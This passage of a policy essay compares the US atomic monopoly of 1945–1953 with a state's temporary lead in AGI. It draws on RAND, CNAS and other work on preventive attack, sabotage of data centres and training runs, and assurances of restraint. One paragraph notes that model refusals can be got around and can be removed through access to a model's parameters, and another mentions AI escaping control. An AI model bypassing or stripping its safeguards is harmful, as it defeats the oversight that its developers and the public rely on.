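Democracy does not rule out preventive war, as a case in which some of these causes were absent shows. In October 2002, 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House of Representatives voted to let President George W. Bush use force against Iraq, and he invaded the following March. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* describes the invasion as a preventive war with consistent public support. The political scientists Jack Levy and Joseph Gochal had already challenged Schweller's claim with a smaller democracy, arguing that Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 largely to forestall the effects of a big Egyptian purchase of Soviet-bloc arms.

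Debs and Monteiro's theory readily explains why the United States, a democracy in both years, attacked Iraq in 2003 but not the Soviet Union in 1948. It could defeat Iraq easily because Iraq was weak, had no powerful ally and could not occupy anything the United States valued, whereas the Soviet Union could occupy Western Europe.

The comparison with Iraq is not decisive, because American attitudes may have changed along with the military odds. In *Preventive War and American Democracy*, Silverstone (2007) describes a norm against preventive war that American politicians and citizens shared for several decades after 1945. In his earlier paper, he found that by 2002 the moral objection survived mainly among liberals in Congress, and that most supporters of the war linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks like those of 11 September 2001. The invasion plan also did not involve dropping atomic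 bombs on cities. Someone who credits morality for the restraint of the 1940s can therefore answer that by 2003 the norm was weaker and the proposed act less terrible.

Buhite and Hamel's combination of practical and moral reasons fits more of the American documents than any single cause does. But it would fit almost any set of documents in which some people raised practical objections and others moral ones, so it does not establish whether either reason would have been enough alone. Testing that would require a case in which a president had to decide whether to attack when the United States could have won quickly without serious retaliation. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but the United States had only 50. By 1954 the American arsenal was large enough, but Soviet bombers could strike back. Silverstone writes that before 1949, material weakness meant that America's moral limits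 "were never truly put to the test".

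## What the episode suggests about a state with a temporary lead in AGI

Some writers on AI expect a government to face Truman's problem again. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. If the United States or China builds it well before the other, that country will have a temporary lead in a technology that might decide a war. The leading country could attack its rival to keep the lead, use the lead to bargain, or let it run out.

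The atomic monopoly is a precedent for a country that is ahead and considers preventive war. The United States had the bomb in the 1940s, while Stalin had no way to destroy the American programme and set out to catch up. Much of the writing on AI concerns the opposite case, in which the country that is behind attacks to stop its rival from getting AGI first. The years 1945 to 1953 offer little evidence about how such a country would behave.

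### What writers on AI expect from a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who think that a state with sole possession of very powerful AI might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the possible result a "decisive strategic advantage", in which a state could get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. It might use newly designed weapons, devastating cyber-attacks or influence campaigns abroad. Patell and Guest are unsure that such an advantage is possible, since the state would also have to limit the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. But they think a rival might start a war anyway because it feared the leader would gain this advantage.

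In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely, though more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive attacks, which can include raids that never grow into wars.

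The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework. They correspond closely to the preventive calculation used for the atomic case.

| Variable in the framework | Corresponding part of the preventive calculation |
|---|---|
| Character of the expected shift in the balance of power | Cost of a later war, and cost of living beside the rival |
| Effectiveness of the preventive strategies | Chance that an attack really removes the danger |
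| Cost of those strategies | Cost of war now |
| Belief that conflict with the rival is inevitable | Chance of a later war |

On this account, the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Import AI infers that people who teach officials how powerful AGI could be may also be giving them a reason to attack.

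The atomic case suggests why a state with a monopoly might be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one. After Hiroshima, American officials knew what they would lose when the Soviet Union got the bomb, whereas the other state has to act on a forecast about a technology nobody has used. AGI might also make an attack easier for the monopolist. But Truman and Eisenhower did not attack, so the case cannot show that a monopolist is likely to.

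In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack would come from the leader's rivals. If one great power raced towards a monopoly on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, the others would sabotage its project, perhaps by covertly spoiling the training of a model, or, if that failed, by destroying its data centres. Since every power would know this, none would dare to seek a monopoly. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Patell and Guest place them at the high end of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

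The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied to Hendrycks and his colleagues in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack. Two governments that watched each other for an undefined danger sign could easily start a war by mistake.

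Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would gather better intelligence on Chinese progress, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its data centres and infrastructure well enough to survive an attack and retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose preparing the country to withstand the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. RAND (2026) adds that resilience also matters economically, because the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption.

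These proposals have much in common with containment. Kennan and Nitze also thought their country could use the wait to make itself safer. The main difference is how they treat the rival. NSC 68 proposed pressing the Soviet Union until its system changed, while Mazarr wants to reassure China.

A Washington think tank has also published a case for keeping force available. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he considers cyber-attacks and, as the last and most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. The headline overstates his position, because he recommends a planning exercise, not a strike. Still, like the advocates of preventive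 war in 1950, he is asking what a leading country should do if it is about to be overtaken.

### How quickly a leader could use AGI as a weapon

For most of the monopoly, the United States had fewer bombs than its war plans required because each one needed scarce plutonium or uranium. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. The limit on AI is therefore more like the shortage of bombers to carry the bombs than the shortage of bombs.

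Copies of a model do not amount to military power, however. Stokes argues that a state with AGI would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. Mazarr expects many of the gains to take years, because people have to validate scientific discoveries and manufacture the resulting goods. He also expects AI to improve faster in some fields than in others, which would leave the leader strong in some and ordinary in the rest.

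How long a state with a lead in AGI needs to prepare for war depends on what it wants to do. A cyber-attack consists mostly of software, and an AI that can write the software may need only a target and a way in. A new missile defence needs factories, tests and trained crews. A lead is useful for war only if it lasts longer than the preparations.

| Use of the lead | Preparation | Time left from an 8-month lead | Time left from a 48-month lead |
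|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | 3 months | 5 months | 45 months |
| New weapon in service | 36 months | None | 12 months |

The atomic monopoly lasted 48 months, but little of that time was usable because the United States had too few bombs for most of it. The war plan Trojan called for 133 bombs. If the stockpile grew evenly between mid-1948 and mid-1949, it passed that number in about March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

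AI leads look much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the United States leads China in frontier models by months. On the invented figures above, a lead of that length would leave time for a cyber-attack but not for a new weapon.

But one state's lead over another depends on more than the quality of its models. A country with slightly weaker models might use them more widely in its factories and armed forces, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts consider application as important as raw capability. A country with the best model may lack the chips to run it on a large scale. Comparisons of released models also miss any stronger model that a company keeps to itself. Theft can close the gap quickly. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and Soviet spies saved Stalin's bomb program a year or two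 in much the same way.

A lead of a few months could also become a large one if, as Patell and Guest describe, a country used its better AI to build still better AI. Plutonium had no comparable effect, since owning a bomb did not help anyone design the next reactor. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones. Which kind AGI would bring is probably the most important open question in the comparison, because the atomic precedent understates what a leader could do if its advantage compounds.

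### Whether an attacker could find and destroy the rival's programme

In 1948 the Soviet bomb depended on a single plutonium reactor, and Washington did not know where it was. Large data centres are harder to hide because they need so much power and cooling. The Modern War Institute at West Point warns that much economic activity may come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. The United States and China will have most of their sites on their own territory, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

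Data centres are already military targets. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon cloud data centres and knocked some American military systems offline. But interrupting a computing service is much easier than ending a large country's AI programme, which also includes chips in other buildings, the people who know how to train models, and the models themselves. Once a model exists, its owner can store copies in many places. An attacker would then face the same problem as American planners after August 1949, who would have had to find finished Soviet bombs as well as the plants that made them.

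Sabotage would probably delay a programme without ending it, as bombing the Soviet reactor would have done. In the earlier invented example, waiting carries an expected loss of 35. Suppose a limited raid brings a loss of 20 whether or not it succeeds and, if it fails, leaves the attacker facing the same danger as before. A raid with an even chance of success then has an expected loss of 20 + 0.5 × 35 = 37.5, which is worse than waiting. The raid is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds about 57 per cent. The real threshold would be higher, since a failed raid would make the rival more hostile and more careful to hide its work.

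Hendrycks and his colleagues could answer that a saboteur might keep the two sides level without destroying everything, by spoiling one long training run at the right moment, and that a covert operation could cost far less than bombing. This reply is fair if the saboteur has good access and knows which run matters. Mazarr doubts that any government's intelligence would be reliable enough, and he wants the United States to disperse, hide and harden its own facilities, steps China could take too.

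### Whether anyone would see the lead ending

The Soviet test was a definite event, and American aircraft detected it within days even though the CIA had expected it to come in 1953. There may be no such event for AGI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable. Stokes describes four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. He warns that these may blur together. A government could spend months in one phase while believing it was in another.

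Officials have good reason to want better assessments of a rival's position. In an exercise reported in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered a scenario in which China crossed the AGI threshold first, and they wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether that gave China a durable advantage. The CIA faced a similar problem in 1950, when its analysts could estimate the number of Soviet bombs but could not agree with the armed services on what Stalin would do with them.

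The pressure for war could be weaker if leaders cannot identify a deadline for acting. Advocates of preventive war in the early 1950s based their arguments on dates such as 1954, and Eisenhower's National Security Council removed one source of urgency when it refused to set a year of greatest danger. If AGI emerges through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, there will be no single day when a leader must act or permanently lose the chance.

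A faster race to AGI could also make leaders more nervous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed adds to the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which each side is unsure what the other has. A faster and more open race might then be safer, because both sides would know how they compared. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because competitors already cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable.

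Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competition gives each side a reason to keep secrets. The history partly supports her, because ignorance of the Soviet programme led to a badly mistaken forecast. But that mistake made officials in Washington feel safer than they were, and it did not cause a war. The more frightening forecasts came later, when officials knew that Moscow had the bomb and tried to guess how fast its stockpile would grow.

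### What the rival could do in return

The Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic bombs before 1949, though its army could have overrun Western Europe. China already has nuclear weapons. An American leader considering an attack on a Chinese AI programme would therefore face a risk closer to Eisenhower's in 1954 than to Truman's in 1948, and so would a Chinese leader considering an attack on the United States. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, made this point in reply to Stokes's study.

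AGI would change that only if it could disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI could neither enable a reliable disarming first strike nor provide a perfect defence. The attacker would have to find and destroy a complicated set of weapons at the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver bombs. He expects even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead would be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely.

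Fearon's argument is strongest for an attack that has to destroy every weapon. It applies less well to attempts to weaken a country without invading it, and he expects AGI to make mass subversion easier and to spread the means of making weapons of mass destruction to small groups. A leader might also wrongly believe that a disarming strike is possible. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI was about to make their missiles useless, they might attack first even if Fearon was right.

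Nuclear weapons do not rule out smaller attacks. Stokes suggests that cyber sabotage might avoid large-scale retaliation. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation are less effective against sabotage or assassination because the victim may not know whom to punish. States without the bomb have often kept their challenges to nuclear powers small to avoid major retaliation. Stalin, for example, closed the roads to Berlin but left the aircraft alone.

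The threat to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, like an atomic ultimatum, also works only if the rival believes that the threatener will act after the threat has failed. By then the rival may be strong enough to prevent the attack, as Mazarr points out, and a government unwilling to risk nuclear war may back down. Covert sabotage would be easier to carry out than the destruction of cities that Churchill had in mind, so a threat of it is more credible, but stopping a determined great power would require a level of violence at which the threat is least credible.

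### Whose consent a government would need

The Atomic Energy Act gave the American government ownership of all fissionable material, and no company could have refused Truman a bomb. His main outside constraint was the need for British airfields. Today private companies develop the leading American models. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that treating the state as one decision-maker is somewhat accurate for China but leaves out many independent American companies that make important choices.

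A company could refuse to help with an attack, publish information that the government wanted to keep secret, or sell access abroad. How much this would restrain a president is uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that the government can buy what it needs, and that in 2025 it made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The government might also become more involved with the companies, and IAPS expects it to do so if China begins to sabotage American AI.

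The companies' independence might not reassure Beijing either. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as an extension of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. A rival that thinks this way will respond to a company's lead as if it belonged to the government. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Commercial rivalry could speed up the race between states without any official deciding that it should.

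The AI might limit what a government could do. Developers write specifications for how their models should behave, and Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty. A model trained this way might refuse to help plan the destruction of a foreign state, a limit the United States did not face with its atomic bombs in 1948. But users can often get around a model's refusals, and someone with access to its internal parameters can remove them with little effort. A government could also build weapons using ordinary scientific work that a model is willing to do, or have one model help design a less restrained successor.

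Britain had influence over American bombers because they needed runways in East Anglia. Allies would have less influence over an AI attack that used only software, since it would not need their bases. A campaign of missiles and bombs would make bases and allied consent important again.

### Whether a leader could promise restraint

A rival deciding whether to attack would want to know how the leading state meant to use AGI. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if AI made this easy. They give two reasons why evidence of present restraint may not convince anyone. A country that behaves well while others can resist it may behave differently when they cannot, and its intentions may change with its leaders or its power.

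Both problems appear in the atomic record. Stalin could learn little from Truman's restraint in 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs, about what an American president would do with a thousand. After Eisenhower took office, he wrote privately to Dulles, wondering whether the country might have a duty to start a war. Stalin could not have foreseen this from Truman's speeches.

Patell and Guest use the study of signals between states to explain which promises a rival should believe. In a simplified example with invented numbers, dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Both want to avoid being attacked while still building AGI, so both want to look restrained.

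| What the leader does | Aggressive leader's gain if it later dominates the rival | Effect on a well-informed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a public promise that costs 20 to break | 100 − 20 = 80 | No reassurance |
| Spends 20 now on a gesture of goodwill | 100 − 20 = 80 | No reassurance |
| Deposits 120 with a third party and forfeits it by attacking | 100 − 120 = −20 | Reassurance, if the rival trusts the arrangement |

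The public promise fails because the leader still gains by breaking it. The gesture fails because an aggressive leader loses the 20 whatever it does afterwards, and will accept that loss to reach a position worth 100. Only the deposit changes the leader's later incentives. Patell and Guest consider such arrangements among the more promising, but the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh world dominance, and governments have almost no experience with them.

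Truman's public rejection of preventive war in 1950 was a promise, and breaking it would have hurt his reputation at home and among allies. Eisenhower's firmest rejection came in a secret paper, NSC 5501, so it could restrain his own officials but could not reassure Moscow.

A rival is likely to be unsure whether decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get it and whether the leader would use it. Patell and Guest think that, given this uncertainty, modest reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance would need to last only as long as the lead.

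Washington and Beijing have begun talks in which they could give such assurances. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After the two leaders met again in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November. In its statement, China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

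This is much less than Baruch and Gromyko were discussing in 1946, since neither government has proposed to hand over its most powerful systems or open its laboratories to inspectors. That may also make it easier to sustain. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic assurances as easy to give, but think that regular contact helps each side notice when the other is becoming alarmed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to argue that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control or spreads to others, could create conditions for cooperation. The atomic record is only a partial test of this, because Washington never made Moscow the direct offer that Stimson proposed.

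### Two readings of the restraint of 1945 to 1953

An optimist can take the episode as evidence that governments do not exploit a temporary lead. Two presidents refused to attack a rival they considered hostile, although some of their officials recommended it. If moral objections, public opinion and doubts about governing a conquered country were enough to stop them, similar concerns might stop a government with AGI.

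On the other reading, the American lead was too weak to exploit. Truman had too few bombs to win quickly, and by the time Eisenhower had enough, the Soviet Union could retaliate. A country with AGI might have a better opportunity than either president had, in which case we could infer little about what it would do from American restraint.

An example with invented probabilities shows how hard it is to choose between the two readings. Suppose an observer at first considers them equally likely. The first reading holds that leaders refrain from attacking 95 per cent of the time, whatever the military odds, while the second holds that they refrain mainly when an attack looks likely to do their own state too much harm. The observer then learns that a leader refrained.

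| Situation the leader faced | Chance of restraint, first reading | Chance of restraint, second reading | Probability of the first reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prospect of quick victory | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Victory likely, with some retaliation | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Quick victory with little retaliation | 95% | 20% | 83% |

The monopoly belongs in the top row, where both readings predict restraint, so it provides almost no evidence for one over the other. The years 1952 to 1954 perhaps fall between the top two rows, since Western Europe would still have suffered badly in a victory over the Soviet Union. Neither president faced the situation in the bottom row, which is the one people have in mind when they expect AGI to give a decisive advantage.

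Other cases weaken the first reading further. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, when each could attack a weaker country without fear of ruinous retaliation. A defender of the first reading could say that these were limited operations with conventional weapons, and that leaders would still refuse to destroy whole cities. But a moral objection limited to mass killing is less useful for AI. An attack that disabled a rival's data centres or missile controls might kill few people at first, so Truman's horror at killing "all those kids" would not obviously apply.

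Eisenhower's question about what to do after a victory might still apply. A government that used AI to break the Chinese state would be responsible for more than a billion people in a country without working institutions. It might hope to avoid this by leaving the rival government in place and controlling it, but that government could rebuild. Someone who expects AI to make permanent control possible would have to explain how, and could not draw the explanation from the history of the bomb.

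The United States held a temporary lead in atomic weapons, expected to lose it and still did not attack the Soviet Union, so a temporary lead does not make preventive war inevitable. One case cannot show how often leaders would make the same choice. Counting Truman and Eisenhower as two cases would add little, because they led the same country against the same rival and relied on many of the same studies. The case is more useful for identifying what to examine. Someone who thinks a lead in AGI would be as hard to exploit as the atomic monopoly would need evidence that turning AGI into military power takes longer than a rival needs to catch up.
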